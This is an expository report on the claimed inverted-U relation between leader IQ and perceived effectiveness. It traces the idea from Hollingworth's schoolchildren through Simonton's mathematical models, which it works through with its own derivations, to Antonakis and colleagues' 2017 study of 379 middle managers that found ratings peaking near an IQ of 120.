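# The curvilinear relation between leader intelligence and perceived effectiveness

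## What the claim says and where it came from

Some psychologists hold that a leader's standing with the people around them rises with intelligence, peaks somewhat above the group's average, and then falls, because the group can no longer follow someone far cleverer than itself. This kind of relation is called curvilinear and is usually drawn as an upside-down U. Dean Keith Simonton, an American psychologist, developed the idea into a mathematical theory in 1985. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested it on managers in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*

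In an invented example, colleagues and subordinates rate leaders on a scale from 1 to 5. Leaders with an IQ of 100 get an average of 3.0, leaders at 120 get 3.8 and leaders at 140 get 3.3. Ratings rise with IQ, level off somewhere near 120 and then fall, but leaders at 140 are still rated higher than leaders at 100. In a similar but milder pattern, say 3.0, 3.8 and 3.9, extra intelligence above 120 adds little but does no harm. Much of the dispute over the theory is about telling that plateau from a real downturn.

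### The IQ scale

An IQ score shows how a person's test performance compares with other people's. Test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 (some older work uses 16). Scores follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, fairly closely, so about 68% of people fall within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. We can therefore work out what share of people score below someone if we know how many standard deviations that person is above the average.

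| Standard deviations above the average | IQ (SD 15) | IQ (SD 16) | Share of people scoring lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 115 | 116 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 130 | 132 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 145 | 148 | 99.9% |

As the table shows, each 15-point step above an IQ of 100 moves a person past fewer people than the last. Going from 100 to 115 moves them past 34 in every hundred people, and going from 115 to 130 moves them past fewer than 14 more. Roughly one person in 44 scores above 130, and one in 740 above 145. Managers as a group score above average, but a study of a few hundred of them will still include few from the range where the downturn should appear.

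### Becoming a leader, looking like one, and getting results

Researchers use the word "leadership" for at least three outcomes. Emergence means getting the position, by election, by promotion or because others defer. Perceived effectiveness is how followers, peers, superiors, voters or historians rate a leader. Objective performance is what the group achieves, measured without asking anyone's opinion of the leader.

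A leader's perceived effectiveness can differ from their actual effectiveness. John Antonakis (2009), in *Predictors of leadership*, retells Plato's story of a ship's captain who is taller and stronger than the rest of the crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and not much of a navigator. He looks like a captain and holds the post, but the ship is in trouble. From cases like this, Antonakis distinguishes two ways a trait can matter. It may equip the leader to do the job, or observers may merely believe that good leaders have it. Intelligence could help in one way and hurt in the other. Antonakis suggests that voters may pass over very clever candidates because they think such people are out of touch with ordinary life.

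Some evidence also comes from management. Zaccaro (2007), in *Trait-Based Perspectives of Leadership*, cites Fred Luthans's 1988 comparison of managers who were promoted quickly with managers whose units performed well and whose subordinates were motivated. It pointed to differences between career success and effectiveness in the job. Zaccaro leaves open whether the traits that win someone a position are the same ones that make them good at it.

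The modern version of the inverted U concerns perceived effectiveness, and Antonakis and his co-authors state that they mean perceptions, not objective ratings. A low rating from colleagues does not show that a team did badly. Popular accounts are less careful about this distinction. Fradera (2017), in *Very intelligent people make less effective leaders*, reported the managers study for the British Psychological Society's magazine under a headline that attributes the judgment to peers and subordinates, but wrote in the opening paragraph that too much intelligence harms effectiveness itself.

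### Hollingworth's schoolchildren

The idea of a best gap in intelligence between leaders and followers goes back to Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who tested and taught very bright children in New York. In *Gifted Children* (1926), she described the popular leaders she had observed among children. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the leader was likely to score between 115 and 130. A child's chances of leading appeared to decrease above 130 and were very small beyond 160. The range depended on the group's average, so a child with an IQ of 160 might well lead a group averaging 130. These patterns assumed that the child's other traits were favourable. The typical leader was also large for the group, good-looking, amiable, courageous and strong.

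Her main example was a nine-year-old boy, J., with an IQ of 190. In an ordinary fifth-grade class, he took almost no part in the other children's play, and his classmates never elected him to anything. The school then moved him to a special class with an average IQ of 164. Before the year ended, his new classmates made him editor of the class paper, "because J. knows so much", and then classroom monitor, "because J. will make us behave". The following year they chose him as captain for contests against other classes, including a spelling match.

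Hollingworth's explanation has two parts. The first, which later writers took up, is that most nine- and ten-year-olds did not understand words such as "reciprocal" and "capitulate", which J. used because they were exact, and they concluded that he was queer. The second is that J. did not much care for tag or mumble-the-peg, and Hollingworth thought that very bright individuals do not seek to lead groups too far below them. Her observations cannot show whether such a child fails to lead because the others will not follow or because the child does not want to lead them.

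They also cannot separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of age and size. Hollingworth pointed out that gifted children were usually the youngest in their classes and therefore smaller than their classmates, and that boys in long trousers did not like taking orders from a boy in short ones. J.'s transfer is a single case, and although it changed the average IQ around him, it probably also put him among children nearer his own age, under a different teacher, in a class that valued what he was good at.

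Some of the evidence in the same book conflicts with the claim. Investigators had reported that gifted children included more popular leaders than chance would produce, and that children with IQs above 140 led as well as those between 120 and 140. Respondents to a 1924 questionnaire of 62 teachers and supervisors in 18 states named popularity and leadership as characteristic of the brightest pupils. Hollingworth answered that these children probably led selected groups, since private schools averaged nearer 120 than 100 and schools in prosperous districts were also above the norm. That is plausible, but she knew of one child with an IQ above 180 whose teachers described an organiser of other children in a group averaging 125, a gap of at least 55 points.

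Hollingworth did not give the famous figure of 30 points in her 1926 discussion of leadership. She wrote in a later paper that a pattern of leadership generally will not form, or will break up, once the gap between leader and led exceeds about 30 points of IQ. The passage also appears in *Children Above 180 IQ* (1942), which her husband Harry completed after her death, according to Feminist Voices' *Leta Hollingworth*. She allowed for rare exceptions and described one just before stating the rule. An eleven-year-old with an IQ close to 180 ran for class president in a senior high school where the other pupils were around sixteen. A rival's supporter said that nobody wanted a president in knee pants. The boy pointed to a portrait of George Washington, reminded the audience that Washington had worn knee pants when he became father of the country, and won by a large majority.

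The 30 points are also hard to carry over to modern research because IQ was calculated differently in Hollingworth's day. A child's IQ was mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who performed like a typical twelve-year-old scored 200. These ratios produce far more very high scores than a normal distribution predicts. With a standard deviation of 16, a score of 180 should belong to about one person in 3.5 million, yet Hollingworth personally knew six such children by 1926. A 30-point gap between two very high scores in her books therefore cannot be read as two standard deviations today.

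The limit is therefore an experienced observer's rule of thumb about which schoolchildren other schoolchildren elect. She did not report how many groups she had observed, or any comparison that would support a limit of 30 rather than 20 or 50. She wrote in 1926 that these phenomena "have been little studied". She restricted her remarks to popular leadership, meaning who emerges as a leader, and did not record whether J. was a good captain.

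### From the classroom to the textbook

Ralph Stogdill's 1948 review gave the idea broader support. *Research on Leadership Traits*, from Tallinn University, says the review covered more than 124 studies from 1904 to 1947 and lists intelligence among the traits in which leaders differed from other members of their groups. According to Zaccaro, the review also indicated that the intelligence of the average member limited the influence of the leader's intelligence. This fits Stogdill's better-known conclusion that people who lead in one situation may not lead in another, since the gap in intelligence between leader and group depends on the group as much as on the leader. Zaccaro also cites Edwin Ghiselli, who reported in 1963 that the relation between intelligence and performance was curved, with very high and very low scorers both less effective as leaders.

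Cecil Gibb wrote the best-remembered statement of the idea in 1969. As Antonakis and colleagues quote him, he granted that every increment of intelligence makes for wiser government, but added that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand". This summarizes the theory well because it distinguishes how well intelligent leaders govern from how much people want them to. But Gibb was generalizing from what the evidence suggested at the time, and little of that evidence compared ratings of leaders with their IQ across a wide range.

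Later teaching material states the point with far more confidence than Hollingworth did. *Multiple Intelligences and Leadership*, a scholarly book, says she found in 1926 that followers did not identify with a leader whose intelligence was too far above their own, but that sentence does not mention that the followers were children. A Tallinn University course page tells students that research indicates a leader's ability should not differ too much from that of subordinates. *Leaders And Leadership*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter, says intelligence is beneficial only if the leader communicates in a way that followers easily understand. These claims may be true, but the confidence comes from repetition, since for most of the period nobody had tested the curve directly. Antonakis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that Simonton's theory had gone without an empirical test for more than thirty years.

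### The straight-line baseline

Researchers did have many correlations. A correlation measures how closely two things follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Intelligence and leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) pooled 151 independent samples from 96 sources in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at .21 after correcting for imprecise measurement, and at .27 after also correcting for range restriction.

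Some of the pooled studies tested leaders' intelligence, while others asked people how intelligent the leader seemed. The impressions gave higher correlations than the tests did. One likely reason is that people who think well of a leader also assume that the leader is intelligent. The most relevant figure for the inverted U is the correlation between tested intelligence and perceived outcomes such as rated effectiveness, which Antonakis and colleagues take from the same meta-analysis as .17. Squaring this correlation shows that a linear relation with IQ accounts for about 3% of the variance in ratings.

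Range restriction weakens a correlation when the people in a study are too much alike. Antonakis explains it with US presidents. If voters chose presidents for their intelligence, all presidents would be highly intelligent, and they would differ so little in intelligence that its correlation with performance would be close to zero, however much it helped them in office. Managers have also been filtered by schooling, hiring and promotion, so a sample of managers understates the correlation that would hold in the general population.

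The standard correction works as follows. Let r be the correlation in the sample, and let U be the standard deviation of IQ in the whole population divided by its standard deviation in the sample. The corrected correlation is

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1)).

With r = .21 and U = 1.3, R is .27, so the increase from .21 to .27 that Judge and colleagues report is about what we would expect if leaders' IQs had a standard deviation of 11.5 instead of 15. The formula assumes that one straight line fits the whole range. If ratings do fall at the highest levels of intelligence, the .27 estimate wrongly extends the upward trend into that part of the range.

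Antonakis and colleagues argue that a linear estimate such as .17 may obscure the true effect if the relation has another shape, and they are right about the arithmetic. With the invented ratings of 3.0, 3.8 and 3.3, and equal numbers of leaders at each level, the best straight line rises by 0.15 for every 20 points of IQ and doesn't show the half-point drop between 120 and 140. When leaders are spread evenly on both sides of a symmetrical peak, the correlation is zero even if IQ determines the ratings completely.

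A correlation of .17 can also arise in many other ways. Ratings might rise with IQ in a straight line while personality, luck and office politics account for nearly all the remaining variation, or they might rise and then level off. Measurement error in the ratings would weaken the correlation further under any of these shapes. We would expect a low correlation if the inverted U were correct, but also under most rival explanations, so finding one is very little evidence either way. To tell the shapes apart, a study has to test for the bend itself, with enough leaders scoring well above the supposed peak to show whether ratings fall, level off or keep rising there.

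## How Simonton's model produces a peak

To test for a bend in the relation between intelligence and leadership, researchers need a prediction of where it should fall, which Simonton's 1985 theory provides. *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton's collection of summaries of his own publications, describes four models, each building on the one before. Model 1 has no peak. Model 2 peaks at an IQ of about 108 and Model 3 at about 119. In Model 4, the peak moves with the group's average intelligence.

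All four models define a person's influence over other group members as either a share of the group or a difference between two shares, but they differ in which members they count. Antonakis and colleagues list the models' assumptions. Intelligence is normally distributed, both in the population and within groups. More intelligent people solve problems better and communicate in more sophisticated ways. Groups differ in how much they care about getting a task done, in how much they care about members' social and emotional needs, and in average intelligence, as a juvenile gang and a national parliament presumably do.

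Let z be the number of standard deviations by which the leader's intelligence exceeds the group's average, and let F(z) be the share of a normal distribution below z, so that F(0) is .50 and F(1) is .84. Simonton uses a standard deviation of 16, so z = 1 is an IQ of 116 in a group that averages 100. IQs below are on that scale unless noted otherwise.

### Model 1: intellectual superiority

Suppose that a group wants its problems solved and that members accept as leader anyone they recognise as a better problem solver than themselves. Everyone less intelligent than the leader will then accept the leader, and influence is simply

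F(z).

Below the group's average, this curve gets steeper as intelligence rises. Above the average, it flattens but never turns down. Simonton states in his abstract that further intelligence makes a negligible difference beyond an IQ of about 120. A leader with that IQ is already ahead of 89% of the group, so a higher IQ can add at most 11 percentage points.

Antonakis and colleagues cite the psychologist Arthur Jensen's remark that 30 points of IQ matter more between 70 and 100 than between 130 and 160. Under Model 1, going from 70 to 100 moves a person past 47% of the population, while going from 130 to 160 moves them past only 3%. If Model 1 alone explained ratings, they would plateau as described earlier, and a study of managers would find only a weak correlation because most managers would already be on the flatter part of the curve.

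### Model 2: comprehension

Model 1 rests on the assumption that everyone can understand the leader. Antonakis and colleagues quote Simonton's two reasons for doubting this: more intelligent people offer more sophisticated solutions, which are harder to understand, and they talk in a more complex way. A brilliant leader's solutions could also be more complicated to implement, according to Scientific American.

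Simonton therefore sets a limit on how large a gap in intelligence understanding can cross. Call it d. He puts it at about one standard deviation, or 16 points. A leader with an IQ of 132 can then reach people between 116 and 132, but anyone below 116 is lost. Influence becomes the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader and still within the limit, which Antonakis and colleagues call the comprehension proportion:

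F(z) − F(z − d).

We can picture this as a window of fixed width that slides along the bell curve with its upper edge at the leader's IQ. The window contains the most people when it is centered on the average, where people are most densely packed. The leader is then half a window above the average, at z = d/2. With d = 1, the window runs from 92 to 108 and contains 38.3% of the group, so the peak is at an IQ of 108.

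Taken literally, Model 2 implies that a person with an IQ of 132 has exactly as much influence as one with an IQ of 84, because the window is symmetrical around its best position. Each can reach 13.6% of the group. Likewise, an IQ of 100 is as good as an IQ of 116. This is hard to believe of a group that has any work to do, and Antonakis and colleagues say Model 2 is mainly useful where social and emotional needs matter more than the task.

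Antonakis and colleagues add a third reason for the downturn, which the formula leaves out. Very intelligent leaders may seem too cerebral, and therefore aloof and unrepresentative of the group. This could lower a leader's ratings even if everyone understood every word. The formula does not distinguish this effect from poor comprehension, so a fall in ratings at the predicted IQ would not by itself show that comprehension was the cause.

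### Model 3: criticism

A leader with an IQ of 108 in an average group has another problem, which is that 31% of the group is more intelligent. These people can find fault with the leader's proposals and may look more competent. A University of Lausanne summary of the theory puts it in terms of keeping rivals at bay. Simonton's third model subtracts this group, the criticism proportion, from the comprehension proportion:

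F(z) − F(z − d) − [1 − F(z)] = 2F(z) − F(z − d) − 1.

The table works this out for d = 1. Percentages may not add to 100 because of rounding.

| Leader's IQ (SD 16) | z | Less intelligent and able to follow | Less intelligent and unable to follow | More intelligent | Model 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 34% | 16% | 50% | −.16 |
| 108 | 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 31% | .07 |
| 119 | 1.19 | 31% | 58% | 12% | .19 |
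| 132 | 2 | 14% | 84% | 2% | .11 |
| 148 | 3 | 2% | 98% | 0.1% | .02 |

As a leader's IQ rises from 108 to 119, comprehension falls by about 8 percentage points but criticism falls by about 19, so the leader gains overall. Only 12 points of criticism remain at 119, and a further rise to 132 removes 9 of them while lowering comprehension by 17 points, which is a net loss.

At the supposedly ideal IQ of 119, 58% of the group cannot follow the leader. This is hard to reconcile with the usual summary of the theory, that the best leader is someone the group can understand. Most of the group doesn't understand the best leader in Model 3 either. That leader scores highest because people who cannot follow count as zero, while cleverer people count as opponents.

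The score also falls much faster below the peak than above it. A leader 16 points below the peak scores about −.06, a drop of .25, whereas a leader 16 points above it scores about .09, a drop of .10. An IQ of 132 is as good as one of about 110. Even at 148 the score is slightly positive, and it stays above the score of a person of average intelligence however far the leader's IQ rises. So Model 3 does not imply that a group would rather follow an average person than a brilliant one. (Model 2 does imply this.)

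The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Leaders with IQs between 115 and 124 have at least nine-tenths of the maximum score, so a study would need very precise ratings to detect differences within that range. The score is also a count of people, which has no fixed conversion into points on a questionnaire. The theory therefore predicts the IQ at which ratings should be highest, but not how many points they should fall above it.

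### Where the 1.2 standard deviations come from

Antonakis and colleagues report the peak of Model 3 for a comprehension limit of one standard deviation. They do not state a general formula, but a little calculus gives the peak for any limit. The formula is this report's own derivation from their description of the model.

Let f(z) be the height of the bell curve at z, which is proportional to e^(−z²/2). The slope of the Model 3 score is

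2f(z) − f(z − d).

At the peak the slope is zero, so f(z − d) must be exactly twice f(z). Dividing one by the other gives

f(z − d) / f(z) = e^(zd − d²/2) = 2.

Taking logarithms, zd − d²/2 = ln 2, and therefore

z = d/2 + (ln 2)/d.

With d = 1 this is 0.5 + 0.693 = 1.193, which is an IQ of 119.1. This matches the 1.2 standard deviations and IQ of 119 in Simonton's abstract. The slope is positive everywhere below this value and negative everywhere above it, so there is only one peak.

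The 2 appears because a leader whose IQ rises just past another member's loses a critic and also gains someone who can follow, and each change improves the score. The same rise moves the window of comprehension up, so the leader loses people at its lower edge, each of whom counts once. Greater intelligence therefore improves the score until there are twice as many people at the lower edge as at the leader's own level.

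### How much depends on the comprehension limit

The limit of one standard deviation is the least well supported number in the theory. Antonakis and colleagues take it from Simonton and cite no experiment that measured how far apart in intelligence two people can be before one stops understanding the other. The limit presumably depends on the subject, since people who cannot follow a proof may have no trouble with a budget. Model 3 changes as follows under other limits.

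| Comprehension limit d (SD) | Peak z | Peak IQ (SD 16) | Score at peak | Score at IQ 132 | Score at IQ 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.64 | 126 | .03 | .02 | .00 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 119 | .19 | .11 | .02 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 122 | .57 | .45 | .16 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 128 | .81 | .80 | .50 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 142 | .98 | .95 | .97 |
| No limit | None | None | None | .95 | 1.00 |

The position of the peak changes little with d. Any comprehension limit from about 0.7 to 2 standard deviations puts the peak at an IQ between 119 and 122. The lowest peak Model 3 can produce is about 1.18 standard deviations above the mean, which occurs when d = √(2 ln 2), also about 1.18. Hollingworth's rule of thumb about a 30-point gap, if treated as a comprehension limit, gives a peak of 121.

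Simonton could have been wrong by a factor of two about how far understanding reaches and still have put the peak in roughly the right place. For the same reason, we could infer very little about the limit from a peak near 120. The limit has a clearer effect on scores above the peak. A leader with an IQ of 148 gets about a tenth of the maximum score with d = 1, more than a quarter with d = 2, and about three-fifths with d = 3.

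As d grows further, the peak moves to IQs that very few leaders have. At d = 5 the peak is at an IQ of 142, but the score is almost level from 132 to 148, so nobody could distinguish it from a plateau. With no limit on comprehension, F(z − d) disappears and the score becomes 2F(z) − 1, which is Model 1 on a different scale and rises steadily. The criticism factor cannot produce a downturn without some failure of comprehension, because a more intelligent leader always has fewer critics.

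### Model 4: the group's own average

Models 1 to 3 compare the leader with the general population. But people sort themselves, and employers sort them, into occupations with different intellectual demands, so Model 4 measures z from the average of the group being led. If a group's average IQ is 110, the best IQ for its leader is about 129, still 19 points above the average.

Simonton's abstract gives the gap between leader and group as 8 to 20 IQ points, depending on the version of the model. The lower end is the half standard deviation of Model 2, and the upper end is close to the peak of Model 3. He also derives the prediction that, across many groups, a group's average IQ should correlate highly with the IQ of its most influential member. Researchers could test this without asking anyone to rate a leader.

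Hollingworth's range for popular leaders includes Model 3's peak, and J.'s success in his new class fits Model 4. But the theory came long after these observations, so the agreement supports it less than a successful prediction would.

Antonakis and colleagues used Model 4 to predict a peak at an IQ of 124 in their own study. They took the subordinates' average IQ to be about 106, the test publisher's figure for clerks and general office workers, and added 18 points (1.2 standard deviations of 15 points each). The prediction depends on that estimate, so if the subordinates had averaged 102, the model would have predicted 120.

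It also requires the group to be as varied as the general population. Companies hire people with similar schooling for similar jobs, so a team will often be less varied. Suppose understanding still crosses a fixed number of IQ points, L, and let s be the standard deviation of IQ within the group. The formula for the gap between the group's average and the best leader becomes

L/2 + (s² ln 2)/L.

With L and s both at 15, the gap is 17.9 points. If s is 12, the gap shrinks to 14.2, and the predicted peak for a group averaging 106 falls from 124 to 120, which happens to be about where Antonakis and colleagues found it. If s is 10, the predicted peak is 118. The peak falls because a leader of a uniform group doesn't need to be far above average to be cleverer than nearly everyone in it. Teams also vary by chance, so a manager with seven subordinates may have two very bright ones or none.

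### Task-oriented and social-emotional groups

Which model applies depends on what the group wants from its leader. According to Antonakis and colleagues, the 18-point gap holds when the group gives roughly equal weight to the task and to its members' social and emotional needs. A purely social-emotional leader would do best about half a standard deviation above the group's average, as in Model 2. The gap widens as the task matters more. When success depends mostly on the task, they think Model 1 fits best and the peak disappears.

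One way to express this is to put a weight w on the criticism proportion. The peak is then at

z = d/2 + ln(1 + w)/d.

With d = 1, the peak rises with w, the weight of criticism. It is at 108 when w = 0 (Model 2), about 114 when w = 0.5, 119 when w = 1 (Model 3) and about 126 when w = 2. As w grows without limit, so does the peak, and all that matters is how few people are cleverer than the leader, as in Model 1. Antonakis and colleagues describe emphasis on the task as having the same effect. Treating w as a measure of that emphasis is still a guess, because a group could care a great deal about its task and have no members who like to criticise.

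Antonakis and colleagues expect chief executives to show much higher peaks, or even a steady rise, because they think chief executives' work is more task-oriented than middle managers'. In partial support, they cite a 2015 study by Jonathan Wai and Heiner Rindermann, which found that people in the top 1% of general intelligence are heavily over-represented among the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. The study doesn't show how the people around these executives rate them.

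A year before publishing the theory, Simonton reported that fame was a J-shaped function of intelligence among 342 European hereditary monarchs, with the long arm of the J at the high end. This is compatible with the theory, because monarchs do not need their subjects to understand them in order to inherit, and historical fame is different from influence in a group. It also shows how much the shape of the curve can depend on which leaders and outcomes are studied.

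This flexibility is psychologically reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. A peak 8 points above the group's average fits a social-emotional group, a peak 18 points above fits a balanced one, and no peak fits a group that cares only about the task. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure what the group wants from its leader before seeing where the ratings peak.

### The people who cannot follow

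Simonton's cutoff is implausibly sharp, since it implies that someone 15 points below the leader understands everything that matters and someone 17 points below understands nothing. But if comprehension instead fades evenly, from complete at no gap to none at a gap of two standard deviations, the average limit is still one standard deviation, and the peak of Model 3 moves only from 119 to 121.

The result depends much more on how the model counts people past the cutoff, who cannot understand the leader. Model 3 treats them as neutral. If they resented the leader and counted as negatively as critics do, the peak would fall back to 108. If they supported the leader half as strongly as people who do understand, the peak would rise to 130. If they trusted the leader completely without following the reasoning, there would be no downturn. Most people follow advice from doctors and engineers without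 being able to reconstruct the reasoning, so neutrality is not an obvious default.

In Model 3, every member who is more intelligent than the leader is an opponent, even one who is only slightly more intelligent and agrees with every decision. In practice, some of these members would be allies, and the best-placed critics may be outside the team. Antonakis and colleagues say that peers' and bosses' perceptions matter as well as followers', since peers and bosses are likely to be the ones who challenge the leader. If so, ratings from subordinates alone might be closer to Model 2, with a peak less far above the subordinates' average intelligence.

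### Why the leader does not simply speak more simply

The most obvious objection to the theory is that a very intelligent leader could use shorter words. Simonton assumes that leaders do not do this, or as Antonakis and colleagues put it, that they honestly signal their level of intelligence, because simplifying may seem condescending to less intelligent members of the group and may make the leader look unsophisticated to peers and more intelligent people. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if leaders could simplify their message and both audiences accepted it, comprehension would be irrelevant and Model 1 would be the better general account.

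In Simonton's model, a highly intelligent leader has a very strong incentive to simplify their speech. A leader with an IQ of 148 scores .02 in Model 3. If this leader learned to talk exactly like someone with an IQ of 119, the score would rise to .19, even if every member with an IQ above 119 were fooled and became a critic. Signalling intelligence honestly would remain the better choice only if seeming condescending lowered the score by more than this gain of .17. The model has no term for condescension, so we can't use it to tell whether the reduction would be that large.

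The dilemma is also worst when the leader has to give everyone the same message at once. A manager can often avoid this by giving the directors the technical argument and the staff a plain version, but that is harder in a meeting that includes both groups or in a speech that journalists will report.

Explaining something well is also different from hiding one's intelligence. A good explanation lets people follow an idea they could not have followed in its original form, which in the model amounts to a larger d. If a leader with an IQ of 132 can be understood across two standard deviations instead of one, the score rises from .11 to .45, which is higher than any leader can score with the shorter reach. Simonton's theory ties the sophistication of a person's communication to intelligence and gives everyone the same limit. If skill at explaining varies a good deal among equally intelligent people,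 the downturn should appear mainly among very intelligent leaders who explain themselves badly.

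## The field test on managers

Simonton's theory predicts where ratings of leaders should peak, so researchers can test it. To do so, Antonakis and colleagues needed managers' scores on an intelligence test, ratings of those managers by the people around them, and an estimate of how intelligent those people were. According to EHS Today's *Are You Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Antonakis thought other researchers had underrated intelligence as a predictor because they had found only modest effects on perceived leadership.

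### The managers and their raters

The study covers 379 middle managers with an average age of 38, about a quarter of them women. Most worked for seven multinational companies, and 28 were attending executive education courses. About two thirds were in insurance or food manufacturing. They were spread across 30 countries, with 139 in Switzerland.

For each manager, the researchers asked the company's human resources office for the names of about twelve raters: six to eight subordinates, three or four peers, and the manager's own boss. This kept managers from choosing people who would be kind to them. The questionnaire was anonymous, and 2,905 people filled it in, an average of 7.7 per manager. Antonakis and colleagues do not report separate results for subordinates, peers and bosses, although Simonton's theory gives them different roles.

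Only 171 managers had complete data, although popular accounts usually give the sample size as 379. The researchers had 16 opportunities to collect data over six years and gave the intelligence test at eight of them, depending on time and logistics. The 171 managers came from four firms and 25 countries. They did not differ detectably from the other managers in personality, age or sex, so the missing scores probably did not bias the results much.

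Antonakis and colleagues also analyzed all 379 managers, using a method that estimates the model from whatever data are available for each person. This makes better use of the ratings and personality scores, but it cannot replace the missing intelligence scores of the other 208 managers.

### The Wonderlic test

The managers took the Wonderlic Personnel Test, which has 50 questions on vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning and a time limit of 12 minutes. The score is the number of correct answers. Antonakis and colleagues converted it to an IQ (with a standard deviation of 15) by a standard approximation:

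IQ = 2 × score + 60.

A score of 20 is therefore an IQ of 100, and each further correct answer adds two points. The 171 managers averaged 25.31, or an IQ of 111. The standard deviation was 6.22 questions, or about 12 IQ points, somewhat smaller than in the general population. The lowest score was 11 (IQ 82) and the highest was 43 (IQ 146). None of the companies reported using intelligence tests to select managers.

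A 12-minute test is a rough measure of any one person. Antonakis and colleagues assumed a reliability of .85, which implies a typical error of about 2.4 questions, or 5 IQ points, in an individual score. They corrected their estimates for this error.

### What the raters were asked

The raters filled in the Multifactor Leadership Questionnaire, a widely used survey of leader behaviour, and four newer scales. Antonakis and House (2014) had developed these scales in *Instrumental Leadership* because they thought the standard survey neglected expertise and strategy. Raters judged how often the manager showed each behaviour, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("frequently, if not always").

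The thirteen scales belong to four families:

- Transformational leaders inspire people with a vision, challenge their thinking and attend to their individual needs.
- Instrumental leaders use their expertise to set strategy and help people do their work. Sample items are "removes obstacles to my goal attainment" and "translates the mission into specific goals".
- Transactional leaders reward people for meeting expectations or step in when something goes wrong.
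- Laissez-faire leaders avoid leading.

Earlier research had found that people associate ten of these scales with good leaders: the five transformational scales, the four instrumental ones, and the one for rewarding good work. They associate the other three with bad leaders. Antonakis and colleagues expected ratings on the ten scales to rise with IQ up to about 124 and then fall, and ratings on the other three to fall up to the same IQ and then rise.

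The questions on the scales are about behaviour, but the answers are still opinions. Antonakis and House describe how a rater who has decided that someone is a good leader may rate that person higher on charisma and lower on laissez-faire leadership, whatever the person does. A low score for inspiring people could therefore mean that a manager rarely tries to inspire anyone, that the attempts fail, or that the rater has a low opinion of the manager in general.

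### Fitting a curve

The researchers fitted an equation of this form to each scale:

rating = a + b₁x + b₂x² + controls.

Here x is the number of standard deviations by which a manager's test score exceeds the sample average. If b₂ is zero, the relation is a straight line. If b₂ is negative, the line bends downward. The slope at any point is b₁ + 2b₂x, and the peak is where the slope is zero, at

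x = −b₁/(2b₂).

For example, if b₁ is .36 and b₂ is −.24, the peak is 0.75 standard deviations above the sample average, which corresponds to a Wonderlic score of 30, or an IQ of 120.

The analysis controlled for age, sex, five broad personality traits, company, country and year. This matters because raters in one country may be more generous than raters in another, and because intelligence may be correlated with traits that also affect ratings. Without these controls, a company with clever managers and unhappy staff could produce a misleading curve.

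### The peak at 120

The table gives the main results for the 171 managers. The squared term is b₂ in standardised units, and the last column gives the reported slope at a Wonderlic score of 35. A result is significant at the .05 level if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time.

| Scale | Squared term | Significance level | Peak IQ | Reported slope at a score of 35 |
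|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charisma, as others see it | −.39 | .01 | 119 | −.82 |
| Acting on values and a sense of mission | −.25 | .05 | 121 | −.48 |
| Inspiring people | −.23 | .10 | 121 | −.43 |
| Challenging people's thinking | −.25 | .05 | 122 | −.45 |
| Attending to individual needs | −.31 | .05 | 121 | −.59 |
| Knowing the organisation and its environment | −.36 | .01 | 118 | −.82 |
| Formulating strategy | −.31 | .05 | 121 | −.58 |
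| Removing obstacles and providing resources | −.32 | .01 | 117 | −.75 |
| Giving feedback on mistakes | −.17 | Not significant | – | – |
| Rewarding good work | −.19 | Not significant | – | – |
| Watching for errors | −.13 | Not significant | – | – |
| Waiting for problems before acting | .13 | Not significant | – | – |
| Laissez-faire leadership | .08 | Not significant | – | – |

Eight of the ten well-regarded scales had a significant downward bend, although the one for inspiring people was significant only at the looser .10 level. Their peaks averaged 30.05 on the Wonderlic, which corresponds to an IQ of 120. In the analysis of all 379 managers, six of the ten bends were significant, and the average peak was about 1.5 IQ points lower.

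The eight significant results are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the same people rated the same managers on every scale and the scales within each family correlate strongly (.63 on average for the transformational scales and .56 for the instrumental scales). A chance pattern in one scale would probably show up in several others. When the researchers combined the scales into one transformational and one instrumental index, both had a significant curved relation with intelligence, with peaks at 121 and 118 respectively.

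Raters also rated their satisfaction with the manager and the manager's effectiveness. Both ratings followed the same kind of curve and peaked at 119, which makes it less likely that the result depends on the wording of particular behaviour items. However, the effectiveness rating is another opinion from the same raters in the same survey, and nobody compared it with sales, costs or any other outcome.

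Intelligence explained a fairly small part of the differences in ratings. With personality, age and sex already in the model, a linear effect of IQ raised the variance explained by only half a percentage point, averaged over all thirteen scales. Adding the squared term raised it by a further 3.4 points. That is about as much as the usual linear correlation of .17 would explain, so the curve is worth taking seriously if it is real. Agreeableness, by contrast, was a strong predictor, which surprised the researchers.

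### Was the prediction right?

The predicted peak was 124 and the observed peak was 120. If the true peak were at 124, the curves should be flat there. The fitted curves were already falling at that point, but their eight slopes were not jointly significantly different from zero (p = .63). Antonakis and colleagues conclude that the difference is within sampling error, but allow that the theory may put the peak slightly too high.

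The prediction was close, since four IQ points are only two Wonderlic questions, though it could easily have been a little different. The researchers assumed that the subordinates' average IQ was 106, but they also mention an estimate of 108, based on Simonton's 1985 paper, which would have moved the prediction to 126. Many raters were also peers or bosses, who may well have scored higher on average than the subordinates.

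They offer two explanations for the lower peak. They may have overestimated the groups' average IQ by four points, or the managers' work may have involved people's social and emotional needs more than they had assumed, which lowers the best IQ in Simonton's theory. They point out that agreeableness predicted ratings well and conscientiousness did not, as expected if relationships mattered more than tasks. The second explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing where the peak was.

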